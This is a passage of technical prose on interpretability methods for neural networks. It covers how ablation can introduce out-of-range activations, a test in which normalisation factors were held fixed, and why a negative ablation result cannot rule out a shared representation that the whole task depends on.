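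Some of the damage may also still come from out-of-range activations. Optimal ablation reduces this problem, but Li and Janson note that any constant may still pass some misleading information to later layers. Gong and colleagues tested one source of disturbance by holding the normalisation factors at their values in the intact network. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, which shows that rescaling was not the main cause of that growth in that network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that claims about which parts are necessary or sufficient hold only for the interventions and contexts tested.

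The choice of components also limits what a negative result can show. Suppose the 16 components of network one each supply a sixteenth of a single internal representation on which every answer depends. The margin could still fall in a straight line as the representation weakens. The test would correctly find that no single component is a bottleneck, even though the whole task depends on one shared structure.
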